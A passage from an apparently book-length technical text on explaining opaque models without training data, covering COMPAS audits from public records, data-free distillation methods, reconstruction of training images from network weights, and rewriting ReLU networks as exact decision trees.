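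This gives up very little privacy. With 1,000 records, changing one of them changes the fidelity by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the holder could meet a privacy budget of 0.1 by adding noise of about one percentage point. Even a much noisier answer would have shown that the credit-card tree had failed. The holder can also help improve the queries. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) proposes training a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones, then using Shapley values to find which features distinguish the synthetic ones.

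All this assumes that the data holder is honest, and a lender accused of unfair refusals has a reason not to be. *RelShap* cites earlier research in which manipulated reference data substantially distorted SHAP explanations. In the example with two opposite explanations, a lender could remove debt from the reasons for a refusal by reporting that its clients' average debt is 0.5 instead of 0.1. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits what a release reveals about individuals but does not require the release to be accurate. A regulator that can demand the records could calculate the averages and the fidelity itself.

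## Auditing the COMPAS risk score with public records

Even when a company keeps its model and data private, its customers may have to disclose the model's outputs. Criminal justice agencies across the United States use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to rate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), has published neither the full formula nor the data behind it, and outsiders cannot get scores for invented defendants. But one Florida county used COMPAS on thousands of people, and Florida has strong public-records laws.

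### The score and the public records

Most defendants in Broward County answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail. The software combines the answers with criminal records into a raw score, then ranks it against a *norm group* of other offenders to produce a number from 1 to 10. According to the developer's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a score of 4 means that 60 per cent of the norm group look riskier than the defendant and 30 per cent look less risky. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. COMPAS gives separate scores for the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one.

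For the violent score, the guide gives a formula that amounts to this:

Violent risk = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × problems with work or education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance.

It does not give the weights. The last three terms are *subscales*, each of which summarises several questionnaire items by a rule that outsiders don't know.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters at ProPublica, a US news organisation, obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial cases, looked up each person's criminal record by name and date of birth, and put the combined data online. They checked 400 cases and found errors in 3.75 per cent. Their best-known finding is that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per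 cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

Each of these records can replace a query because it pairs facts about a person with the model's score. Unlike invented inputs or generated tables, these records of real people have the real frequencies and correlations. A surrogate's fidelity on records not used to fit it is therefore its fidelity under P, at least for Broward County. However, an auditor cannot choose which input is scored next, and the public file lacks most of the questionnaire answers.

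### Two models trained on the same people

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) designed *Distill-and-Compare* for this situation. They train two models on the same records and features, a *mimic model* to predict the score and an *outcome model* to predict what the person did. Any difference between the two models may show where the score departs from what the outcomes justify.

To find such differences, an auditor has to be able to subtract one model from the other. There is no obvious way to do this with two decision trees, which may ask different questions in a different order. Tan and colleagues therefore use *additive models*, which assign points to each feature separately and add them up:

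Total = *h*₀ + *h*₁(*x*₁) + *h*₂(*x*₂) + …

The total is the prediction when the model predicts a score, but for a yes-or-no outcome, a fixed formula converts the total into a probability. Suppose a lender gives applicants risk scores, and an auditor fits both models to the lender's records.

| | Points in mimic model | Points in outcome model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 2 | 2 | 0 |
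| One missed payment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three missed payments | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Income below €1,500 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Income from €1,500 to €2,400 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Maria, with three missed payments and an income of €1,900 a month, gets 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 points from the mimic model and 6 from the outcome model. The difference comes entirely from her missed payments, which the lender's score penalises more heavily than past repayments justify. Plotting the points against the number of missed payments gives that feature's *curve*. Software usually divides a continuous feature such as income into ranges, as *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains, so the feature's curve is a series of steps.

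A purely additive model cannot represent a rule such as "missed payments matter only if income is low". To capture such rules, Tan and colleagues can add terms for pairs of features, and an auditor can plot these terms too.

The two models must be on the same scale before one can be subtracted from the other. A Chicago police risk score, for example, barely tracked the real risk below 350 points but rose sharply with it above that. Tan and colleagues transformed such scores to have a straight-line relation to the log-odds of the outcome, which COMPAS scores already had.

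They also retrained both models on many random splits of the data to see how much each gap between the curves varied. The 95 per cent confidence interval is the average gap plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of

variance of mimic curve + variance of outcome curve − 2 × their covariance.

The last term is needed because both models learn from the same people, so some of their random errors cancel out. Each interval applies to one point on a curve, such as age 50, so an auditor who inspects many points should expect a few false alarms. The variance estimate tends to be too high, which partly offsets this problem.

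### Results for four scores

Tan and colleagues tried the method on four scores. In the table, "error" is the root-mean-square difference, in points, between the real score and the imitation. AUC measures how well the additive outcome model ranks people by risk.

| Score | Data | Range | Additive mimic's error | Random forest's error | Outcome model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-Frisk | 126,457 police stops, 2012 | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
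| Chicago Police | Arrest records, 2012–2016 | 0–500 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 0.95 |
| Lending Club | Loans, 2007–2011 | 2–36 | 2.60 | 2.48 | 0.69 |
| COMPAS | Fewer than 7,000 defendants | 1–10 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 0.74 |

The first two served as checks. Other researchers had proposed the Stop-and-Frisk score to predict whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered these numbers and gave the other features zero points. This was an easy test, because the score is itself additive and all its inputs were in the data.

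The Chicago score estimates the risk that a person will be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 features but said their model used only eight. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model all 16, and its curves were flat for the eight unused features, which included race and sex. The outcome model used those features, so they contained information about shootings that the score did not use.

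The outcome model for Lending Club, an online lender, showed that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than afterwards. The effect was much weaker in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its score.

For COMPAS, the two models agreed closely on how risk rises with the number of prior offences, and on age between 20 and 70. They disagreed in four places:

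- The mimic model gave 18- and 19-year-olds low scores, while the outcome model put their risk at or near the highest.
- The models also diverged for people over 70.
- The mimic model rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes justified.
- It also rated women as too risky and men as not risky enough.

The age results are based on few people. Only 3 per cent of the sample were between 18 and 20, and 0.5 per cent, or at most about 35 people, were over 70. The result for race has a different weakness. The outcome is a new arrest, and police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. If so, the outcome model overstates their risk, and the real gap is larger than the measured one.

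The choice of algorithm can also change the apparent effect of race. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of additive model to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. One showed no effect of race and another showed a strong one, although they were about equally accurate. An algorithm that tends to use few features can shift the effect of race onto correlated features. Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm for both of their models, which makes the comparison fairer, but their confidence intervals do not account for how the gap might change with another algorithm.

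More importantly, the mimic imitates COMPAS poorly. If scores were evenly spread from 1 to 10, always guessing the average would give an error of 2.87. The mimic's error is 2.01, which would mean it reproduces only about half of the variation in the scores. A random forest did no better, even though it can represent far more complicated rules.

### Testing for missing features

One explanation is that COMPAS uses information that the public file lacks. Tan and colleagues tested for this in four steps.

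1. **Train both models** on the available features.
2. **Measure two errors for each person:** how far the mimic model is from the real score, and how far the outcome model's prediction is from what the person did.
3. **Correlate the two errors** across everyone in the data.
4. **Calculate a confidence interval** for the correlation. If it lies clearly above zero, the data probably lack something that affects both the score and the outcome.

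Suppose two defendants have the same age and criminal record, but one has a serious drug problem that the public file does not mention. If COMPAS counts drug problems, the mimic model will underestimate that person's score. If drug problems also lead to new offences, the outcome model will tend to underestimate their risk of reoffending. Both models will then tend to make large errors for the same people.

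The correlation for COMPAS was between 0.10 and 0.13. For the other three scores it was close to zero, and no interval went above 0.03. Sample size does not seem to be the main problem. Adding about 3,000 people who had scores but no known outcomes reduced the mimic's error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

A correlation of about 0.1 is weak evidence on its own, because it can have other causes. For example, outcomes are hardest to predict for people at medium risk, and a score limited to 1 to 10 has the most room to vary in the middle. But the developer's documents support the finding. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, counted the questionnaire items behind each subscale. Outsiders could calculate four of the 26 items in the general score and 11 of the 26 in the violent score. They had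 none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected to a journal article's claim that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, and said that the risk assessment uses six. The counts are compatible if an "input" can be a whole subscale, and most of the 137 questionnaire items assess a person's needs rather than their risk.

The test can also miss hidden inputs. If COMPAS penalised people for something that has no bearing on reoffending, leaving out that input would cause errors in the mimic model but not in the outcome model, so the two models' errors need not correlate. An auditor would especially want to find such an input, because it would raise people's scores for no good reason.

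### The dispute over age and criminal history

Rudin and colleagues argue that the missing items make the mimic's curves unreliable even for features in the data. Suppose a score ignores age but adds two points for unemployment, which the public file does not record. If 60 per cent of defendants under 25 are unemployed and 20 per cent of older defendants are, the mimic will give the younger group 0.8 more points on average. Its predictions will be as good as the data allow, but its age curve will reflect the effect of unemployment on the score.

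Rudin and colleagues' own method uses the lowest scores instead of the average ones. They plotted the raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the cloud of points. The people on this edge should have no earlier arrests and no points from any subscale, so their scores should differ only because of age. This works even if the hidden answers correlate with age, as long as three assumptions hold: the score adds up separate contributions, no subscale can lower it, and at most ages the data include someone with the minimum on every subscale. They could check the last assumption only for the subscales they had data on.

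The edge flattened with age, whereas the published formula, taken literally, implies a straight line. In their estimate, fitted to 100 people, the general raw score falls by 0.28 between ages 25 and 30 but by about 0.11 between 55 and 60. The curve is highest for the youngest defendants, whereas Tan and colleagues' mimic model gave 18- and 19-year-olds low scores. One possible reason is that very young defendants answer the hidden questions differently, which would appear in the mimic model as an effect of age.

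The shape of the age curve matters for the debate about race. ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and later reoffending. Rudin and colleagues objected that this analysis assumed a straight-line effect of age, though the final version of their paper (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) refers only to "a specific form for age". ProPublica's published table uses three age bands, not a straight line, but the bands cause a similar problem. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, nearly half of the fall between ages 20 and 70 is within the middle band, 25 to 45. If Black defendants in that band are younger on average, as they are in the data as a whole, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

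After subtracting the age curve, Rudin and colleagues used machine learning to predict the rest of the score. Adding race reduced a random forest's error only from 0.533 to 0.524. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. This result does not show whether the scores match the outcomes for each race, so it does not settle whether the gap that Tan and colleagues found is real.

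Rudin and colleagues also found surprisingly little dependence on criminal history. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for the developer, Northpointe, pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the analysis had counted charges. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers their reply. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared, and they now thought that cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history.

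On age, Northpointe called the formula in its guide "clearly informal" and said transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. That seems fair, although the passages they quote do not confirm the particular curve.

### People and questions outside the records

The Broward file describes only people whom the county arrested and scored in two particular years, so analyzing it cannot show how COMPAS scores kinds of people who never entered a Broward jail. Other agencies may also choose a different norm group, which can convert the same raw score to a different number from 1 to 10.

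The public sample also has a selection error. ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so its two-year file should include only people scored by 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied this limit only to people who did not reoffend. The file therefore includes 998 reoffenders too many, which raises its two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

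Keeping extra reoffenders probably harms Distill-and-Compare less than it seems to. It multiplies everyone's odds of reoffending in the data by roughly the same factor, about 1.4, if people scored later resemble those scored earlier. In an additive model of the log-odds, this changes the intercept but not the curves. The higher odds would still badly mislead someone who used the outcome model to estimate a defendant's actual risk.

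Records also cannot replace a query that changes one fact and keeps the rest the same. Northpointe's guide includes a rare comparison close to this, for a hypothetical person with several past arrests for violence. The person's violent score is 3 at age 51 with a first arrest at 33, and would be 8 at age 25 with a first arrest at 16. The example confirms that age matters a great deal, but it changes both ages at once, so it does not separate their effects.

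Northpointe replied that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables and the scoring process. If so, an agency could run such comparisons for the people it scores. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score and only later noticed an error on his form. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Rescoring the form with the corrected answer would have shown whether it had.

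## Rebuilding inputs from the network itself

An explainer who has a network's weights but no records may still be able to recover realistic queries from them, because weights fitted to the training data retain some information about it. Most research on extracting this information comes from *data-free distillation*, which trains a new network, the *student*, to imitate an existing one, the *teacher*, without the teacher's training data. The usual aim is a smaller model that can run on a phone, but a student, like a surrogate, needs queries to learn how the original model behaves.

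Most of the methods search for inputs. The program starts with random values and uses the weights to calculate how the output would change if each value rose slightly. It then adjusts all the values a little to move the output in the desired direction, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The simplest version, *activation maximisation*, searches for an input that makes a chosen output or internal unit respond as strongly as possible. For the loan network, maximising "refuse" might produce an applicant with no income and twelve missed payments, though hardly anyone like that applies.

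The same happens with images. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) used a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They adjusted random noise until the teacher assigned it to the intended class. A student trained on the adjusted noise classified only 13.6 per cent of real test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Better methods therefore add requirements to the search.

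### Activation summaries saved with the model

Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017), in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the data holder for help. The holder runs the training data through the finished network and saves a summary of the *activations*, the values that its internal units take. The explainer then searches for inputs that reproduce them:

Rebuilt input = the *x* that minimises the distance between φ(*x*) and φ₀,

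where φ(*x*) stands for the activations that *x* produces and φ₀ for activations drawn from the summary.

The simplest summary records only the mean of each output-layer unit and how those units vary together. Many different inputs can produce the same final values, so other versions summarise every layer or save a compressed form of the activations themselves. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, a student reached 77.3 per cent accuracy with the output-layer summary, 85.6 per cent with all layers and 92.5 per cent with the most detailed record, compared with 98.9 per cent when distilled on real images. On photographs of celebrities, the output-layer summary gave 54.1 per cent accuracy for a yes-or-no attribute that was close to evenly split, little better than guessing.

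The data holder has to make these summaries while the training data still exist, and releasing them involves the same trade-off between usefulness and privacy as releasing a histogram or a synthetic table.

### Class similarities in the last layer

Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, use only the finished network. The last layer of a typical classifier has one list of weights for each class, and a class's score rises when the previous layer's values line up with its list. They treat each list *w* as the network's template for that class and measure the similarity of two classes by the angle between their templates:

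*C*(*i*, *j*) = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) / (length of *w*ᵢ × length of *w*ⱼ).

Suppose the loan network could give three answers, with templates (1, 0) for "approve", (0.6, 0.8) for "review" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "refuse". Each template has length 1, so the similarity of "approve" and "review" is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The program then rescales each row of similarities to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the row's smallest value and dividing by its range.

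| | Approve | Review | Refuse | Row after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1, 0.78, 0 |
| **Review** | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6, 1, 0 |
| **Refuse** | −0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.44, 1 |

Each rescaled row supplies the settings of a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The settings must be positive, so a tiny number has to replace each zero. A class's average probability is its setting divided by the row's total, so targets drawn from the first row average 56 per cent "approve", 44 per cent "review" and almost nothing for "refuse". Multiplying the whole row by 0.1 keeps these averages but puts nearly all the probability on one answer in most targets. Nayak and colleagues drew half their targets with the 0.1 multiplier and half without it.

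For each target *y*, the program searches for an input that makes the teacher give those probabilities:

Rebuilt input = the *x* that minimises −Σ *y*ₖ log *T*ₖ(*x*),

where *T*ₖ(*x*) is the teacher's probability for class *k*. For a target of 70 per cent "approve" and 30 per cent "review", the search might find an applicant whose income is slightly above the usual cut-off. The queries thus include borderline cases between classes that the network treats as similar, and few between classes it treats as opposites.

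Nayak and colleagues trained a student network on inputs rebuilt from its teacher. It reached 98.8 per cent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.3 per cent when distilled on real images. The gap was about ten points on two harder datasets. The student reached 79.6 per cent instead of 89.7 on pictures of clothing, and 69.6 per cent instead of 80.1 on CIFAR-10.

With only two classes, the method loses its main advantage. Each row holds a 1 for its own class and a smaller number for the other, and rescaling always turns these into 1 and 0. Every target is therefore nearly certain, whatever the weights are, and the search is no longer directed at borderline cases. Many two-class networks also have a single output, so they have no second template to compare. The two-class case matters for explanation because all eight of Marton and colleagues' datasets have yes-or-no outcomes. The method also makes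 the same number of inputs for each class, whereas the credit-card network predicts "default" for only about a quarter of real clients.

### Averages in normalisation layers

Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale activations during training and keep a running mean and variance for them. These numbers remain in the finished model, so nobody has to prepare a separate summary. DeepInversion, the method that Yin and colleagues introduced, searches for a batch of images that minimises

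classification error + image penalty + α × Σ over layers (|μ′ − μ| + |σ′² − σ²|).

The classification error is small when the teacher assigns each image to its intended class, and the image penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In the last term, μ and σ² are the stored means and variances, μ′ and σ′² are those of the generated batch, and α weights the term. Because this term compares averages, the batch as a whole has to be typical, but individual images don't have to resemble training images.

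The stored variances can show which features occur together. In an earlier example, 30 per cent of applicants had both a low income and missed payments, and the rest had neither. If each problem is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose a unit in the network's first layer adds the two. The variance of the sum would be 0.42 if the problems were independent, but it is 0.84 because they always occur together. An explainer who knew how common each problem was and found 0.84 in the normalisation layer could conclude that no applicant had only one of them.

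In a network with 23 features and 128 first-layer units, like the credit card network, the 128 means stored in a layer like this would generally be enough to work out the average of every feature. The 128 variances would narrow down the features' 276 variances and covariances but not determine them all. But simple networks for tables often have no normalisation layers. Vision transformers, a common type of large image model, also lack batch normalisation, so Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Model Inversion*, had to drop the matching term when they applied DeepInversion to them.

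Where the averages exist, they help a lot. On CIFAR-10, a student trained on images made with only the first two terms reached 30.0 per cent accuracy. Adding the third term raised this to 91.4 per cent, compared with 95.4 per cent for the teacher. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a student trained on 140,000 generated images reached 73.8 per cent, while its teacher, a network of the same design, reached 77.3 per cent.

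Yin and colleagues also trained students on real photographs from MS COCO, a different public collection. After 90 passes through the training images, these students reached 72.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.0 per cent for students trained on generated images. Generating 215,000 images took 2,800 GPU hours, or about 260 with a faster version of the method. Someone explaining a model may therefore have little reason to generate images if suitable public photographs are available. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also chose the penalty weights to maximise the student's measured accuracy, which requires real labelled images.

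### Searching for disagreement

Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, train a second network, the *generator*, to turn random numbers *z* into inputs on which teacher and student disagree. The two sides pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

Student minimises, generator maximises: average of Σ *T*ₖ(*x*) log(*T*ₖ(*x*)/*S*ₖ(*x*)), with *x* = *G*(*z*).

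Here *T*ₖ and *S*ₖ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class *k*, and the sum is zero when they are equal for every class. The generator takes one step to increase the disagreement, then the student takes ten steps to reduce it on the same inputs, so the generator has to produce different inputs to raise it again.

On CIFAR-10, one student reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.0 per cent when trained on real labelled images. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 94.1 per cent, compared with 95.9 per cent when distilled on real images. Micaelli and Storkey chose their settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them for the house numbers, because someone without data could not tune them. Yin and colleagues added a similar disagreement term to DeepInversion, which raised their CIFAR-10 student from 91.4 to 93.3 per cent.

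This approach would help with the debt buyer's network. The surrogate that always predicts "no default" disagrees with the network only in the crowded corner square, so a successful search would have to end there. But if the network also predicts default in the nearly empty strip, and the surrogate is a tree with one question, the search moves to the strip whenever the tree fits the square, and back to the square whenever the tree fits the strip. Disagreement shows where the surrogate is wrong but not how many clients are affected. Ordinary trees are also a poor fit for this method, because the generator learns from how the surrogate's output responds to small changes in the input, and an ordinary tree's output stays the same until the input crosses a cut-off. Soft trees do respond to small changes.

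Micaelli and Storkey considered whether the generator might keep producing inputs from regions where the teacher was never trained. They found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 put most random noise in the same class, so a student can easily match the teacher on noise and the generator gains little by producing it. After about a tenth of the training, most generated images were patterns that mean little to people, but the student still learned from them. These results are less reassuring for tabular data, because the credit-card network gave different answers across large regions that contain almost no clients, and a generator could produce many inputs there.

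A generator can also keep producing the same few kinds of input, which is called *mode collapse*. Shao, Zhang and Wang warn in *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025; first published in a journal in 2023) that this happens easily when the method uses only the teacher's final layer. Matching the normalisation averages makes mode collapse less likely.

### Recent results from outputs alone

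Training the generator also requires white-box access, because it uses the teacher's weights to calculate which changes to an input would increase the disagreement. Two 2026 papers present methods that don't use the weights.

Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026), in *ZOPGA-KD*, use the scores that the teacher gives each class. To find out how to change an image, their program adds a little noise in eight random directions *u* and sees what happens to *J*, the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the intended class:

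Estimated slope = average over *u* of [(*J*(*x* + σ*u*) − *J*(*x*)) / σ] × *u*.

It moves the image along this slope until the teacher is 99.9 per cent sure or 2,000 steps have passed.

In *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have access only to the teacher's top answer. They make abstract pictures by mixing noise at several scales, distorting the result and blending pairs of pictures along irregular outlines. They train a first student on the teacher's labels for these pictures. They can look inside this student, so they use it to make the pictures more different from one another, and then train the final student on them.

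The table gives accuracy in per cent. The comparison for Mukherjee and colleagues is the same student distilled on real images, and for Vo and colleagues it is the teacher, which has the same design as the student.

| Dataset | Study | Student | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Mukherjee and colleagues | 97.4 | 99.0 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Vo and colleagues | 98.6 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
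| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Mukherjee and colleagues | 80.1 | 88.5 | 8.4 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Vo and colleagues | 84.0 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mukherjee and colleagues | 91.3 | 94.6 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vo and colleagues | 83.4 | 95.2 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Vo and colleagues | 52.9 | 78.4 | 25.5 |
| Blood cells | Vo and colleagues | 74.0 | 98.2 | 24.2 |

Black-box methods have therefore come close to the earlier white-box results on CIFAR-10, but large gaps remain on harder or more specialised images. Mukherjee and colleagues' scores are also slightly inflated, because they tested the student on real images after every pass and reported the best result. Their CIFAR-10 result required 200,000 generated images and 161 million queries. With 40,000 images, the student reached 88.0 per cent using about 44 million queries, which few model owners would allow an outsider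 to make.

Vo and colleagues also tested uniform noise, the image equivalent of uniform queries. It gave 96.5 per cent on MNIST but only 14.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. Replacing it with the composed pictures added 64 points on CIFAR-10, 59 of them from mixing noise at several scales. So most of the improvement came from general knowledge of what photographs look like, not from the teacher. A table of loan applicants has no such general pattern, so the explainer would need knowledge of the particular business.

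### From a trained student to an explanation

A good student does not by itself explain its teacher, because it is usually another network that nobody can read. These studies also mostly report the student's accuracy on the original task, not its fidelity to the teacher. For the best CIFAR-10 student from Yin and colleagues, the two networks' accuracies show only that they agree on between 88.7 and 97.8 per cent of the test images.

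Micaelli and Storkey came closer to measuring fidelity. They took real test images that the teacher and student networks put in the same class, altered each one step by step until it crossed into another class, and compared the two networks' probabilities along the way. Their student matched the teacher better than a student distilled on real data did. This is encouraging for describing a model's decision boundaries, although the altered images are not real cases.

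None of these studies fitted a short tree or formula to rebuilt inputs and tested its fidelity on real records. Such simple models are likely to do worse than large students. When Vo and colleagues distilled their CIFAR-10 teacher into a much simpler network, accuracy fell from 83.4 to 32.0 per cent. Some of that drop would probably have occurred even with real training images, but a three-question tree is even simpler than that network. A large student can also learn the teacher's behaviour on both odd and real inputs, which a short tree cannot.

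Rebuilt inputs are also hard to check. The survey *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (2021) notes that estimating the quality of a set of optimised images requires training a student on it. Even then, researchers judge the student on real images, so an explainer without real images would again need the data holder's help.

Researchers can instead study the rebuilt inputs directly. Dean and Sarkar (2023), in *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data*, use activation maximisation to make one *prototype* image for each class, then compare the activations that the prototypes cause. The less similar the activations are across classes, the better Dean and Sarkar expect the network to be. As they trained a network on a growing share of CIFAR-100, its test accuracy rose from 55.6 to 72.3 per cent and its dissimilarity score from 0.71 to 0.81. But this was a single network, and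 it had also trained for longer at each stage, so the score may partly reflect training time. The score also cannot be used to compare networks for different tasks, since it was higher for a network with 53 per cent accuracy on one dataset than for a network with 94 per cent on another.

The prototypes also activated the most important units far more strongly than the training images did. They are closer to caricatures than to typical members of a class, so they are poor examples of the inputs the network usually receives.

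A rebuilt image may still expose a fault in the network. Hu and colleagues found that searching for a sunflower could also produce a gardener, and searching for a bird could produce mountains and a lake. They treat this as a defect because a student model may learn the same false associations. For an explainer, these extra objects could be a useful clue that the network associates birds with lakes. To confirm this, the explainer would have to change the background of a bird picture and see whether the network's answer changes.

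### When the rebuilt inputs are training data

Queries should resemble the training data, but if they resemble it too closely, they may expose the people it describes. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered recognisable training images from the weights of two-class networks. They relied on a mathematical result about certain networks that have trained for a very long time. In the limit, and apart from their overall scale, the weights θ satisfy

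θ = Σ λᵢ *y*ᵢ × (slope of the network's output at *x*ᵢ with respect to the weights),

where *x*ᵢ is a training example, *y*ᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its class, and λᵢ is zero or positive. For a linear model, the slope is simply *x*ᵢ, so the weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Only the examples closest to the decision boundary have a λ above zero, so only those can be recovered.

The program starts with random images and random λs and adjusts both until the right-hand side comes as close as possible to the known weights. This can work because each weight gives one equation, so there can be more equations than unknowns. One of the networks had about 4 million weights, while its 500 CIFAR-10 training images contained about 1.5 million pixel values.

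Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of images from this network and from a similar one trained on 500 handwritten digits. The reconstructions were a little noisy but very similar to the originals. But the conditions were favourable. Both networks were small and made no errors on their training images after a million passes through them. Their first layers also started from unusually small weights, which made the reconstructions much better. The researchers used the real training images to pick out the best results. Reconstruction became harder with more training images, and the study did not test tables or text.

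Ordinary searches for inputs reveal less than the full method. When Haim and colleagues only maximised or minimised the output of their image networks, they got noisy or blurry pictures of a whole class. But in a test with two features and 20 training points, the same search recovered seven of the points closely enough to count as matches, and the full method recovered all 20. Even a blurry class picture can reveal personal information if the class consists of photographs of one person, as it may in face recognition.

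Usefulness and privacy therefore conflict, but only partly. A surrogate needs queries with realistic frequencies and combinations, and DeepInversion pursues these by matching averages over the whole training set rather than individual records, but it does not guarantee that a rebuilt input won't resemble a real person. If the developer trained the network with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee also covers anything an explainer later computes from the weights alone. Without differential privacy, an explainer should be as careful about publishing rebuilt inputs as real records, and a developer who releases the weights cannot assume that the training data remain private.

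## Predicting an explanation from the network's weights

Methods that reconstruct inputs use the network's weights to produce queries, then fit a surrogate to the network's outputs. But the weights determine the output for every input, so in principle a program can skip the queries and turn the weights directly into a readable description.

### Rewriting a network as an exact tree

Many networks, including those in Marton and colleagues' tests, consist of *ReLU* units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, passes on the total if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Two such units are enough for the loan network:

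Score = max(0, 2 × missed payments − 2) + max(0, 2.5 − income) − 1,

with income in thousands of euros a month. The network refuses anyone with a score above zero, which means anyone who has missed two or more payments or earns less than €1,500. Each unit is either on or off, so a tree can ask about them one at a time.

| More than one missed payment? | Income below €2,500? | Score |
|---|---|---|
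| Yes | Yes | 2 × missed payments − income − 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 2 × missed payments − 3 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 − income |
| No | No | −1 |

This tree matches the network's score for every applicant and can be built without data. Maria, with three missed payments and €1,900 a month, is in the first row and scores 3.6. An explainer with the weights can therefore find the exact formula behind her refusal from her record alone. But the formula holds only within its row. It implies that she would be approved if she earned more than €5,500, although income stops affecting the score at €2,500.

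*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exact tree exists for every ReLU network in which information flows only from input to output. However, the tree can be too large to be practical, because each extra unit can double the number of branches. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, notes that 64 units in the first layer already give 2⁶⁴ branches. Some branches contradict themselves, such as one requiring an income both below €1,000 and above €2,000, and a program can remove these without any data. For a tiny network that had learned *y* = *x*², this pruning cut the tree from 16 leaves to 5. The credit-card network is far larger, and its tree could have about 2 × 10²⁵ leaves even after pruning, by a standard formula for how many regions 128 flat cuts can make in 23 dimensions. Each question in the tree would also combine all 23 features, as in a soft tree.

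In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) make the conversion practical by building only the branches that training records reach. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes, compared with about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years for an earlier exact algorithm from *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020). The newer method's trees match their networks to the precision of the computer, but Monke and colleagues concede that the trees are "possibly too complex to understand" and summarise them as feature importances.

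This shortcut needs the training data, so an explainer without records cannot use it. Aytekin also suggests dropping branches that no training case reaches, which also requires that data. A complete description of the network is possible without data, but a short one has to leave out most branches, and choosing which to keep requires some idea of where the real cases lie.

### Learning from artificial networks

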